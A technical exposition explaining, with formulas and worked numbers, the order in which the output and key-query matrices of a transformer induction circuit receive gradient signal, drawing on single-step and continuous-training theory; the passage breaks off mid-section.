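# The order in which the weight matrices of an induction circuit receive gradient signal

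## The induction circuit, its matrices and the meaning of gradient signal

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads, one in an early layer of a transformer and one in a later layer, that together continue a repeated pattern. Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models, and they process text as a sequence of words or pieces of words, called tokens. If the text so far contains "a b" and the current token is again a, the circuit raises the model's predicted probability that b comes next. It does this for any a and b, including pairs that were never adjacent in the training data.

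Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found the circuit in two-layer attention-only models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads appear abruptly at an early stage. They argued that these heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, though their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Crosbie and Shutova later added evidence from intervention in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they disabled a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance.

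The circuit works only once several weight matrices have taken the right form, and each is of little use without the others. The gradient that reaches one matrix therefore depends on what the others have already learned, so the order in which they learn needs explaining.

### How an attention head moves information

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total kept separately at each position. Each layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in, so after a few layers the vector at one position is a sum of several embeddings. At the end, the model compares the vector at the current position with an output embedding for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called a logit, and the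 softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector $x_t$ at the current position by a query matrix $W_Q$ and the vector $x_s$ at each position up to and including the current one by a key matrix $W_K$. The inner product of the two results is the attention score:

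$$\text{score}(t,s) = (W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_s) = x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s .$$

Softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head multiplies each $x_s$ by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at position t. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separate from what it moves. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, and they do so only through their product, so one can treat them as a single key-query matrix.

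The attention weights depend on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. With four positions, one score of 1 and three of 0, softmax gives the matching position a weight of 0.48 and the others 0.17 each. If the key-query matrix grows fivefold, the matching position gets 0.98. When all scores are near zero, as at the start of training, the head averages over all the positions it can attend to.

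In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) reduced this machinery to the minimum that still supports an induction circuit. Their model has two layers with one head each. They set both query matrices to the identity and froze the embeddings, the first layer's value and output matrices, and the second layer's value matrix at random values. They trained the three remaining attention matrices: the first-layer key-query matrix $W_K^1$, the second-layer key-query matrix $W_K^2$ and the second-layer output matrix $W_O^2$. A fourth trainable matrix, a linear feed-forward layer, can store which token usually follows which across the training data; they removed it when they studied the circuit by itself.

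### One sequence, step by step

In this example, a text has the tokens "a b c a" at positions 5 to 8, and a does not occur before position 5. The model should predict b at position 9. The tokens do not start at position 1 because the first token of a text has no predecessor and can attend only to itself, which would complicate the example.

The first layer contains the previous-token head, in which $W_K^1$ must make every position attend to the one before it. Position 6 then receives a copy of a, position 7 a copy of b, and position 8 a copy of c. The frozen matrices $W_V^1$ and $W_O^1$ scramble these copies, so we write a′ for the scrambled a. Position 6 now holds b, its own positional vector, and a′, which identifies the preceding token as a.

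In the second layer, the current position, 8, holds a. The matrix $W_K^2$ must give a high score to the combination of a in the query and a′ in the key. Only position 6 carries a′, so softmax puts most of the weight there. This head, the induction head, therefore attends mostly to the token that followed the earlier a.

Once the head attends to position 6, which contains b, it passes the whole contents of that position through the frozen matrix $W_V^2$, which scrambles them again. To predict b, $W_O^2$ must map the scrambled b to b's output embedding, which raises the logit of b, and ignore the scrambled a′ and the scrambled position.

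A single attention layer cannot do this, because b at position 6 and a at position 8 initially share nothing that a key-query matrix could match. In a preliminary experiment with ordinary one- and two-layer transformers, Bietti and colleagues used sequences in which certain trigger tokens each had a fixed successor that changed from one sequence to the next. From the second occurrence of a trigger onwards, the two-layer model predicted the successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same throughout training and 95% when they varied. The one-layer model reached around 55%.

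### Weight matrices as associative memories

All three jobs have the same shape: given one vector, respond to a particular other vector. A matrix can store such a pairing as an outer product. For an input vector u and an output vector v, the outer product $v u^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is $v_i u_j$. Multiplied by any vector x it returns $v\,(u^\top x)$, that is, v scaled by the overlap between x and u. An associative memory is a weighted sum of these products,

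$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top ,$$

and the strength of a stored pair can be read off as $v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$. (The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ have nothing to do with the coordinate α introduced below.)

The approximation holds only if different embeddings are nearly orthogonal, which random vectors are when d is large. If the d entries of each vector are Gaussian with variance 1/d, every vector has length close to 1, and the inner product of two different vectors is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.09 at the d = 128 that Bietti and colleagues mostly used. Multiplying an embedding by a random matrix gives a new vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to the original, so a and a′ can be told apart even when they are in the same residual stream.

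A small example shows both the storing and the noise. Let there be three tokens a, b and c, with input embeddings $u_a, u_b, u_c$ and output embeddings $v_a, v_b, v_c$, all of length 1, and let any two different inputs, or any two different outputs, overlap by 0.1. Store "a gives b" and "b gives c":

$$W = v_b u_a^\top + v_c u_b^\top .$$

Multiplying the matrix by $u_a$ gives $v_b + 0.1\,v_c$. The dot products of this vector with the three output vectors are 1.01 for b, 0.2 for c and 0.11 for a. The correct output, b, scores highest by a wide margin, but the $0.1\,v_c$ term is interference from the second pair, and each further pair adds a little more. The memory recall probe of Bietti and colleagues applies the same test to a trained matrix and measures the fraction of wanted pairs for which the correct output scores highest.

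With this device the circuit fits into three formulas. Let $p_t$ be the embedding of position t, $w_E(k)$ the input embedding of token k and $w_U(k)$ its output embedding. Bietti and colleagues give a target form for each trained matrix, for sequences of length T and a set Q of tokens that can act as triggers. The first-layer key-query matrix pairs every position with its predecessor:

$$W_K^1=\sum_{s=1}^{T-1} p_{s+1}\,p_s^\top .$$

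The second-layer key-query matrix pairs each possible trigger with its own scrambled copy from layer one:

$$W_K^2=\sum_{k\in Q} w_E(k)\,\big(W_O^1W_V^1w_E(k)\big)^\top .$$

The output matrix pairs each token's scrambled value with its output embedding:

$$W_O^2=\sum_{k=1}^{V} w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2w_E(k)\big)^\top .$$

Each key-query matrix has the query on the left and the key on the right. The paper's appendix uses the transposes, which only swaps the sides.

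These forms were first constructed by hand, but training can also produce them approximately. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer in which all the query, key, value and output matrices were trainable. Each input was a sequence of item-label pairs followed by an item whose label the model had to predict. When they rewrote the trained weights in terms of the token and position embeddings, a single diagonal or subdiagonal dominated each layer, which is the pattern that the three sums produce. Some noise remained from the random initialisation and data sampling.

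That regularity allows a much smaller description. In a simplified version of the model, Muşat and colleagues proved that training from zero moves the weights along only 19 directions, and observed that three of these make up the induction circuit. The coordinates α, β and γ are the model's positions along those three directions.

| Matrix | What it pairs | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix, $W_O^2$ | a retrieved token with the prediction of that token | γ |
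| Second-layer key-query matrix, $W_K^2$ | the current token with positions that carry a copy of it | β |
| First-layer key-query matrix, $W_K^1$ | each position with the one before it | α |

The three coordinates correspond to the circuit's matrices by function, and the correspondence is looser for γ than for the other two. The simplified model of 2025 has no separate output matrix in its second layer, so γ is in the final linear layer, in the block that reads what the second head has retrieved. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same three coordinates for a wider class of tasks and also places γ in the final layer.

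### What "learned first" can mean

A claim that the output matrix is learned before the key-query matrices could refer to the first non-zero gradient, the largest gradient norm, the first gradient component in a useful direction or the first visible behaviour. Within a single training run, the order can depend on which of these is used.

The first non-zero gradient is the weakest criterion, because it depends on the initialisation and provides little information about learning. The output matrix $W_O^2$ is a factor in the formula that Bietti and colleagues derive for the gradient of $W_K^2$. If $W_O^2$ is exactly zero, nothing the second head retrieves reaches the prediction, and the gradient of $W_K^2$ is also zero. With small random initial weights, as in real training, all three matrices receive some gradient at the first step.

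The gradient norm for a matrix is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of its gradient. It is easy to record because it can be computed without knowing what the matrix should learn, but for the same reason it includes sampling noise from the current batch and any association that temporarily lowers the loss, whether or not the circuit needs it. Bietti and colleagues calculate that a single gradient step on $W_O^2$ writes both the wanted pairs and a spurious set that comes from the blurred output of the untrained first head, and both sets add to the norm.

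What the theory is about is the part of the gradient that builds the circuit. Write $W^\ast$ for the target form of a matrix, L for the loss and $\langle A,B\rangle$ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of A and B. The gradient signal is the projection of the negative gradient on the target:

$$s(W)=\frac{\langle -\nabla_W L,\;W^\ast\rangle}{\lVert W^\ast\rVert}.$$

The negative sign appears because gradient descent moves against the gradient. Since $W^\ast$ is a sum of outer products $v_j u_i^\top$, the numerator equals the sum of $v_j^\top(-\nabla_W L)\,u_i$ over all wanted pairs. This sum applies the readout of an associative memory to the gradient instead of the weights, and it measures how fast a small step raises the scores the circuit relies on. Dividing by $\lVert W^\ast\rVert$ keeps a target with many pairs from getting a higher value merely because it is larger.

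The squared gradient norm equals the squared signal plus the squared size of the component perpendicular to the target, so the norm can be far larger than the signal but never smaller. If one matrix has gradient norm 10 and signal 0.5, and another has norm 2 and signal 1.5, ranking by norm puts the first ahead by a factor of five, even though the second is moving towards its target three times as fast. This is not an extreme case, because a matrix with d = 128 has 16,384 entries, and a gradient in a random direction would typically have a signal less than a hundredth of its norm.

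In the reduced models the difficulty mostly disappears. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to α, β or γ is the projection of the full gradient on the direction that the parameter measures. Up to sign and scale, this derivative is the gradient signal. The gradients that Musat and colleagues analyse in their 2026 paper are of this kind, and they are the closest published counterpart to the definition used here. However, the definition registers a rise in the right scores even when the wrong scores rise equally, although softmax cancels any change that all scores share. The recall probe avoids this problem by comparing right with wrong, but it measures the accumulated weights rather than the current gradient.

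An induction circuit's behaviour becomes visible only after gradients have changed its matrices, and a matrix can learn much of its role before then. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head purely by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of predicting that token next. When Bietti and colleagues trained only the output matrix, it learned the correct associations, but prediction accuracy stayed poor because the second head was still averaging over the whole sequence.

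The emergence time of a coordinate or matrix is when it first passes a stated threshold. Muşat and colleagues set the threshold at 1/2 for each coordinate and count the circuit as present once all three coordinates have crossed it. A coordinate that starts at zero is the sum of its past gradients, so one that receives an early but faint signal can still emerge late.

Theory of simplified two-layer transformers predicts a top-down order: the output matrix, then the second-layer key-query matrix, then the first-layer key-query matrix. Bietti and colleagues showed that three gradient steps taken in that order are enough to build the circuit. Muşat and colleagues proved that the coordinates emerge in the same order when all three matrices train at once. Do the gradient norms measured in real training also follow this order?

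## Theory by single gradient steps: weights as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues derived the top-down order by calculating what a single step of gradient descent writes into each matrix when the matrices are trained one at a time. A step changes a matrix W by $-\eta\nabla_W L$, where η is the step size and L is the loss. Their Theorem 3, stated informally for a simplified setup, is that one step on each matrix, in this order, can build the circuit. The calculation keeps only the leading terms.

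### The model and the data

The model is the simplified two-layer transformer described above, but for this calculation its three trainable matrices start at zero. The gradient is the population gradient, the average over every sequence the data distribution can produce, so it contains no sampling noise. Bietti and colleagues leave out the feed-forward layer. They argue that it would learn each token's common successors early, because the current token strongly predicts them, and that the remaining loss would then come mostly from tokens that can be predicted only from the context.

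Each sequence has one trigger token q and one output token o, which follows q wherever q occurs in that sequence. Both tokens, and those that fill the rest of the sequence, are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The sequence ends at the second occurrence of q, at position T, and the loss counts only the prediction of the next token, y = o. The first trigger is at position $t_q$, and the output token after it is at $t_o=t_q+1$. In "c a b d a", the trigger is a, $t_q=2$, $t_o=3$, and the correct answer is b. Each new sequence has a new pair, so memorising that b follows a doesn't help the model predict the answer.

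### What one step stores

In the simplest case the input is a single token z, and a matrix W sits between a fixed input embedding and fixed output embeddings. Lemma 1 gives the gradient as

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{k=1}^{V}\mathbb E_z\big[(\hat p(k\mid z)-p(k\mid z))\,w_U(k)\,w_E(z)^\top\big],$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability for token k and p the true one. Every term is an outer product of an output embedding and an input embedding. If the model gives k too little probability after z, the step strengthens the pair (z, k), and if it gives too much, the step weakens it. A matrix trained this way therefore becomes an associative memory automatically. The loss is also convex in W, so repeated small steps approach the best solution.

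Inside a transformer the input to a matrix is usually a sum of several embeddings, so Lemma 2 covers an arbitrary input vector x:

$$-\nabla_W L=\sum_{k=1}^{V}p(y=k)\,w_U(k)\,(\mu_k-\hat\mu_k)^\top,\qquad \mu_k=\mathbb E[x\mid y=k],\quad \hat\mu_k=\frac{\mathbb E[\hat p(k\mid x)\,x]}{p(y=k)} .$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the average input when the answer is k. When W is zero, the model gives every token probability 1/V, and if all answers are equally common, $\hat\mu_k$ is the average input over all answers. The step then pairs k with the difference between the two averages, so any component of x whose average is the same for every answer cancels.

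Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with an input $x=w_E(y)+p_t$, the sum of the answer's embedding and the embedding of a random position unrelated to the answer. Both averages include the same mean position vector, so it cancels in the subtraction, leaving $w_E(k)$ minus the mean token embedding. After one step, the score of the correct token is about η/V, and that of a wrong token is of order η/V². With V = 1000 and η = 1, these are about 0.001 and 0.000001. The classifier is almost perfect, even though the position embedding is as large as the token embedding in each input.

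### The step on the output matrix

While both key-query matrices are zero, each head averages over all the positions it can attend to. $W_O^2$ therefore receives an unordered mixture of the whole sequence from the second head, with weight 1/T on each position.

The mixture still carries information about the answer. If y = k, then k is certain to be at position $t_o$, while the other positions have nearly the same distribution as before. With V = 1000 and T = 20, a given token occurs on average 0.02 times in a random sequence and about 1.02 times in a sequence whose answer it is. Lemma 2 turns this excess into an association. The excess token has weight 1/T in the mixture, the answer is k in a fraction 1/V of sequences, and the step multiplies both by η:

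$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2W_V^2\,w_E(j)\;\approx\;c_O\,\mathbb 1\{j=k\}+O\!\left(\frac{\eta}{V^2T}\right),\qquad c_O=\frac{\eta}{VT}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. These are the pairs in the target form of $W_O^2$, each with strength $c_O$.

The position vectors cancel as in the example, but the output of the first head does not. That head also averages, so every position from $t_o$ onwards contains some of the scrambled copy of the output token, which also depends on the answer. The step therefore also stores the spurious pairs mentioned earlier, from the copy of k (scrambled again by $W_V^2$) to the prediction of k. Their strength is $\tau c_O$, where τ is the expected value of $\sum_{t=t_o}^{T}1/t$. For T = 20 and $t_o$ = 10 the sum is 0.77, so the spurious pairs are about three quarters as strong as the wanted ones. Bietti and colleagues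 suggest that later training may remove them once the attention is focused.

Predictions hardly improve, because the matrix now raises the logit of every token in the context by the same amount per occurrence.

### The step on the second-layer key-query matrix

Write $\Phi_1=W_O^1W_V^1$ and $\Phi_2=W_O^2W_V^2$ for what each head does to a vector after retrieving it. Let $x_t$ be the vector that the second head retrieves from position t, $h_t$ the vector it uses as the key there, and $\bar h$ the average key. With the query on the left, as in the previous section, Lemma 4 gives

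$$-\nabla_{W_K^2}L\Big|_{W_K^2=0}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{V}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\Big[\big(\mathbb 1\{y=k\}-\hat p(k)\big)\;\big(w_U(k)^\top\Phi_2x_t\big)\;x_T\,(h_t-\bar h)^\top\Big].$$

The middle factor, $w_U(k)^\top\Phi_2x_t$, is the amount by which attending to position t would raise the logit of k. If k is the right answer and attending to t would raise its logit, the step pairs the current query with the key at t. The factor is zero while $W_O^2$ is zero, so $W_K^2$ does not move. After the first step, the factor is about $c_O$ where position t holds k and near zero elsewhere, so the whole gradient is proportional to $c_O$.

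The position that matters is $t_o$, because it always holds the answer. Its key is still the average of the scrambled tokens at positions 1 to $t_o$, since the first head has not learned anything. The copy of the trigger makes up a share $1/t_o$ of that key. It is also present in the keys at all later positions, in shrinking proportions, and absent from the keys before $t_q$. With T = 20 and $t_o$ = 10, its share is 0.10 at $t_o$ and about 0.05 in the average key, so subtracting the average leaves about 0.05, or roughly 1/T. This small excess is enough to identify the trigger. The resulting score between a trigger j and the copy of a token i is

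$$w_E(j)^\top W_K^2\,\Phi_1w_E(i)\;\approx\;\frac{\eta\,c_O}{VT}\left\{\Omega\!\left(\tfrac1T\right)\mathbb 1\{i=j\}+O\!\left(\tfrac TV\right)\right\},$$

where Ω(1/T) means at least a constant times 1/T. The wanted pairs have i = j, and their strength is about $c_2=\eta c_O/(VT^2)$.

The second term in the braces bounds the contribution of all positions unrelated to the trigger or its output. The wanted pairs are guaranteed to win only if 1/T exceeds T/V, which means V must be larger than T². A vocabulary of 1000 and a length of 20 meet this condition, since T² is 400. In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, V is 65 and T is 256, so T² is about a thousand times larger than V, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the experiments in the same paper. They acknowledge that the bound is crude, and a tighter one might cover this case.

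### The step on the first-layer key-query matrix

The first head affects the prediction only by changing the keys of the second. To make this dependence tractable, Bietti and colleagues replace the second softmax by its straight-line approximation around zero. Let $a_{ts}$ be the first head's attention weight from position t to position s, and let $\bar x$ be the average of the vectors $x_t$. The logit of token k is then a constant plus

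$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w_U(k)^\top\Phi_2(x_t-\bar x)\big)\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,\big(x_T^\top W_K^2\,\Phi_1x_s\big).$$

This rearrangement of the formula behind Lemma 5 shows why the gradient of the third matrix, $W_K^1$, depends on the other two. The first bracket contains $W_O^2$, and the second contains $W_K^2$. If either matrix is zero, the whole expression is zero whatever the first head attends to, and so is the gradient of $W_K^1$.

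After the first two steps, the first bracket is large where position t holds the output token, and the second is large where position s holds the trigger. Both are reliably large at once only when $t=t_o$ and $s=t_q$. In the data, the output token always comes directly after the trigger, so this pair of positions is always (t, t−1). This is why the previous-token head emerges, even though the loss has no explicit term for previous positions.

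When the first head averages over t positions, a small increase in one score changes the corresponding weight by roughly 1/t of that increase. Only sequences whose first trigger is at t−1 contribute to the pair (t, t−1). Collecting these factors gives, for s ≤ t,

$$p_t^\top W_K^1\,p_s\;\approx\;\frac{\eta\,c_O\,c_2\,(T-1)}{T^2\,t}\left\{P(t_q=t-1)\left(\mathbb 1\{s=t-1\}-\tfrac1t\right)+O\!\left(\tfrac1V\right)\right\}.$$

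The score is highest for the position directly before t, as the circuit requires, and it contains the product $c_Oc_2$.

### How large the three steps are

This example uses V = 1000, T = 20 and η = 1, with all order-one constants set to 1 and position t = 10 for the third matrix. The first trigger is about equally likely to be at any position, so $P(t_q=t-1)$ is close to 1/T.

| Matrix | Score after one step | Value if η = 1 throughout | Step size for a score of 1, if the earlier matrices have scores of 1 |
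|---|---|---|---|
| $W_O^2$ | $c_O=\eta/(VT)$ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| $W_K^2$ | $c_2=\eta c_O/(VT^2)$ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 400,000 |
| $W_K^1$ | $\eta c_Oc_2/(T^2t)$ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4,000 |

At η = 1 the correct pairs score higher than the wrong ones in all three matrices, so the memory recall probe would count each matrix as learned. But the circuit would still do nothing, because a score of 10⁻¹⁰ leaves the attention practically uniform. Even a score of 1 would give the matching position only 12.5% of the weight when the other 19 positions score zero. Reaching 95% requires a score of about 5.9.

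The three steps build a working circuit only if each stage gets its own large step. Bietti and colleagues account for this by choosing steps on the key-query matrices that are large enough to make the softmax sharp. The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ is so small mainly because it includes the two small strengths before it. The last column of the table shows that once $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ have scores of 1, $W_K^1$ needs the smallest step of the three.

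*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) proves the first two stages for a related model. The model has a single attention layer, and each position's input already includes the previous token, so there is no $W_K^1$ to train. The algorithm takes one gradient step on the value matrix, which also serves as $W_O^2$, and then one on the key-query matrix. With a single possible trigger, the theorem requires the product of the two step sizes to be at least of order V³ log V, or about 7 × 10⁹ for V = 1000. The product of the first two step sizes in the table is 8 × 10⁹, though the models differ enough that the closeness is partly luck. Only the product has a lower limit, because the second gradient is proportional to what the first step stored. To learn an induction head, the model also needs the distance between the two occurrences of the trigger to vary enough across training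 sequences. Otherwise it learns to copy from a fixed position.

### How much of the order the calculation explains

Bietti and colleagues chose the order of the steps themselves, but their lemmas show that the signal for $W_K^2$ is proportional to what $W_O^2$ has stored, and the signal for $W_K^1$ is proportional to what both have stored. If all three matrices start at exactly zero and each gets a single step, no other order works, because a step on $W_K^2$ before $W_O^2$, or on $W_K^1$ before $W_K^2$, changes nothing. The freezing experiments in the same paper support the dependence of $W_K^2$ on $W_O^2$.

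Ordinary training updates every matrix at every step, so the order depends on their relative speeds, which the single-step formulas do not determine. If all three matrices share one step size η, the first score is proportional to η, the second to η² and the third to η⁴. At η = 20,000 the scores are 1, 0.05 and 0.25, so the first-layer key-query matrix $W_K^1$ has a larger score than the second-layer one, $W_K^2$. With an emergence threshold of 0.2, $W_K^1$ would count as learned and $W_K^2$ would not. Showing that the order is a property of training therefore requires Muşat and colleagues' proof, in which all the coordinates change at once.

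The assumption that the weights start at zero also matters. Bietti and colleagues expect random initial weights to behave in much the same way if the dimension d is large. At d = 128, a random initial matrix gives any pair of embeddings a score of about 0.09, which is about 1,800 times the 5 × 10⁻⁵ that one step with η = 1 adds to the correct pairs in $W_O^2$. The initial noise is negligible only if the step is large or if many small steps add up to a large one.

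The linear approximation of the second softmax is exact in the limit of small scores, but the preceding step has to make the scores of $W_K^2$ large for the head to focus eventually. Before the first head has learned anything, the trigger's copy makes up about 1/t of the key at each position t from $t_q$ onwards, so the score there is $c_2/t$. If $c_2$ is 6 and the first trigger is at position 10, its score is 0.6. Softmax then gives that position 1.8 times the weight of a position with score zero, while the approximation gives it 1.6 times the weight. If the first trigger is at position 1, its score is 6, and the ratio is 403 under softmax but 7 under the approximation. The third step is therefore reliable only for moderate scores or for triggers that appear late.

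At this stage, the share 1/t is largest at $t_q$, so the second head attends slightly more to the trigger than to the token after it. Bietti and colleagues point out that the model is then likely to predict the trigger itself, which is usually wrong, but for the third step they set the predicted probability of every token to 1/V. The two are compatible while the logits are small, since the trigger can then be the top prediction with a probability barely above 1/V, but they conflict once the second-layer matrices are strong.

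Another simplification limits which parts of the residual stream each component reads. In the second step, the queries and values contain only the token and its position, while the keys contain only the first head's output. In the third step, the first layer attends using only positions and copies only tokens. In a real transformer, all of these components read the full residual stream. The restriction on the values matters most, because it removes the unwanted pairs that the first step wrote into $W_O^2$. Without it, every position after $t_o$ would appear slightly useful for predicting the answer, by about $\tau c_O/t$, and the second step would strengthen the keys at those positions too.

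The calculation also assumes orthogonal embeddings and unlimited data. The orthogonality assumption matters more for larger vocabularies. If $W_O^2$ stores V pairs of equal strength in d dimensions, the score of a wrong pair fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2/d+V/d^2}$ relative to the score of a correct pair. At d = 128 this is 0.14 for the 65 characters that Bietti and colleagues used and 0.28 for a vocabulary of 1000. In the larger vocabulary, the highest of the 999 wrong scores would typically be about 0.9, close to the correct score of 1, so the example in the table needs a larger d than the experiments did.

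The output matrix seems to need little data. Bietti and colleagues estimated the averages in Lemma 2 from batches of 32 sequences of 256 tokens, with five random triggers per sequence, and checked whether the difference of averages identified the right output token. A handful of batches, or tens of thousands of tokens, gave a usable signal, and higher dimensions made the task easier. The test used a simplified input without the first head's output, and it did not cover the key-query matrices, whose signal is far weaker. Kawata and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee for their key-query step, but it requires at least on the order of V³ sequences for that matrix and V⁵ for the value matrix. For a vocabulary of 65 tokens, V⁵ is more than a billion. These numbers are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, and the experiment with the output matrix suggests that they are much larger than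 needed.

### When all the matrices train together from the start

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* that earlier theory relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as training one component at a time and freezing part of the weights. They analysed an attention-only transformer with residual connections and relative positions, in which all the attention and output matrices train together from a small random initialisation. After s steps of size η, the leading term of each weight matrix is a matrix of corpus statistics multiplied by a scalar factor. The factor is sη for the output matrix, (sη)²/2 for the value matrices and (sη)⁴/8 for the key-query matrices. For a two-layer model, the result holds up to a total step sη of about 0.04, where the three factors are 0.04, 0.0008 and 0.0000003.

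The output matrix is therefore well ahead of the key-query matrices here too, although nobody chose the order. But the leading term is the same in every layer, so the result does not put the second-layer key-query matrix ahead of the first-layer one.

The difference probably arises because the first layer can lower the loss by itself in the model of Im and colleagues, where the value matrices are trainable and the residual stream carries the first layer's output straight to the final prediction. Bietti and colleagues freeze the first layer's value and output matrices at random values, so its output is nearly orthogonal to every output embedding and can help only through the second head. The early key-query matrices of Im and colleagues store general correlations between tokens, based on which tokens follow each other and which share a context, whereas the induction circuit needs pairs between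 a token and its own copy. The result of Im and colleagues describes how the matrices first grow, but it doesn't establish when each of them starts to receive the circuit's signal.

### Relative positions

The formula for $W_K^1$ has a practical weakness because the score at position t for attending to the previous position is proportional to 1/t. The score at position 200 is a hundredth of the score at position 2, even if first triggers are equally common at both. The model also has to store each pair of neighbouring positions separately.

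Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, a paper first posted in December 2024, repeated the three steps with relative positions. When position t looks back at position s, the first layer's key contains a vector $r_{s-t}$ that encodes only the distance between them. The queries and values contain no position at all. The target for the first-layer matrix becomes

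$$W_K^1=\sum_{k\in Q}w_E(k)\,r_{-1}^\top ,$$

which pairs every token in the set Q of possible triggers with "one step back". The steps on $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ give the same strengths as before. The third step still contains the product $c_Oc_2$, so the dependence on the other two matrices remains, but it now adds up the evidence from all positions:

$$w_E(v)^\top W_K^1\,r_{-1}\;\approx\;\frac{\eta\,c_O\,c_2}{VT}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{P(t_q=t-1)}{t}.$$

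Wang and Sato's final formula has a prefactor of 1/T instead of 1/(VT). But in the preceding lines of their proof, only the term for token v contributes at leading order to the sum over the vocabulary, so the factor 1/V should remain.

With that factor, the score for V = 1000 and T = 20 is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ at η = 1, about 40 times smaller than with absolute positions at t = 10. The score is smaller because a token gains its association only when it is the output token, once in V sequences, while an absolute position gains its association whenever the first trigger is directly before it, about once in T. Relative positions therefore make the first-layer signal equal at every position, though not stronger, so one sufficiently large step is enough for the whole sequence.

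Wang and Sato also trained both versions. On sequences of length 256, the first-layer matrix stored over 90% of the desired associations with relative positions, but with absolute positions it missed most of those beyond position 128. In another test, they trained on length 128 and evaluated on length 256. With absolute positions, average attention to the previous token fell from 0.55 over the first 128 positions to 0.20 over all 256, and prediction accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. With relative positions, attention fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, and accuracy rose from 87% to 90%. The first test is more informative, because in the second the model with absolute positions had never trained on positions beyond 128.

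The gain comes with a limitation that follows from the new target. With absolute positions, the first head can find the previous token whatever the current token is, but with relative positions in this form, it has to learn to look one step back separately for each token. Wang and Sato note that the induction circuit does not activate for tokens outside the training distribution.

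## Theory by continuous training: all three matrices moving at once

Muşat and colleagues worked out how fast the matrices learn relative to one another, which the single-step calculation does not determine. They studied a small transformer whose matrices all start at zero and train together. The time the output coordinate γ takes to emerge grows in proportion to n, the number of item-label pairs in the context, while the times for the second-layer coordinate β and the first-layer coordinate α grow in proportion to n².

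### The task and the model

The task uses the item-label sequences described earlier. In "a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃ b₃ a₂", for example, n is 3, the query is the final a₂ and the correct answer is b₂. Items and labels are random d-dimensional vectors, drawn anew for each sequence, so the model can't store their associations in its weights. Each item also has a random position vector $p_i$, and its label has $Mp_i$, where the fixed matrix M swaps the two halves of the vector. The model can therefore use the position vectors to match each label to its item, which is equivalent to looking one step back. The query has no position vector.

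The model has two attention layers, each with one head, a single merged key-query matrix, and no value or output matrix. Each head's output is appended to the residual stream instead of added to it, so the vector at each position grows from 2d numbers to 4d and then 8d. This prevents the retrieved copies from interfering with anything else, much as in an additive stream of very high dimension. A final linear layer turns the 8d numbers at the query into a predicted label, and the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the correct label vector. The three weight matrices have 28d² entries in total, or 28,672 for d = 32.

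### From thousands of weights to three coordinates

The proof that training moves these weights along only 19 directions holds for any d and n. It assumes zero initialization, population gradients, and isotropic data, meaning that rotating all the items and labels together leaves the data distribution unchanged.

Suppose that every block of weights linking token vectors to token vectors is a multiple of the identity matrix. Rotating all the items and labels then leaves the attention scores unchanged, because they depend only on inner products, and rotates the prediction along with the correct answer. The loss doesn't change, so the average gradient must be the same before and after. A rotation E also turns a gradient block G into $E^\top GE$, so G must be a multiple of the identity, the only kind of matrix that this leaves unchanged for every E. The gradient step therefore preserves the form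 of the block. By a similar argument, the position-to-position blocks must be combinations of the identity and M, and the token-to-position blocks must be zero. Zero weights already have this form, so training from zero never leaves it. There are 3 free coefficients in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the final layer.

At the end of training, the three values that make up the circuit, α, β and γ, stood out from the other 16. To test whether those 16 help the circuit form, Muşat and colleagues removed them and trained only α, β and γ, with d = 32, n = 16, a learning rate of 1 and batches of 256 sequences. The circuit formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner. This result comes from experiments on a few model sizes, whereas the restriction to 19 directions is a theorem. The 2026 generalisation by Musat and colleagues, which uses cross-entropy loss and an additive residual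 stream, has 28 directions instead of 19.

### The three rates of change

For the emergence times, Muşat and colleagues keep only α, β and γ, make all the input vectors orthogonal with length 1, and let the query always repeat the last item. They also stop positions from attending to themselves. Only the last label can then retrieve the queried item, so two attention weights describe the whole circuit:

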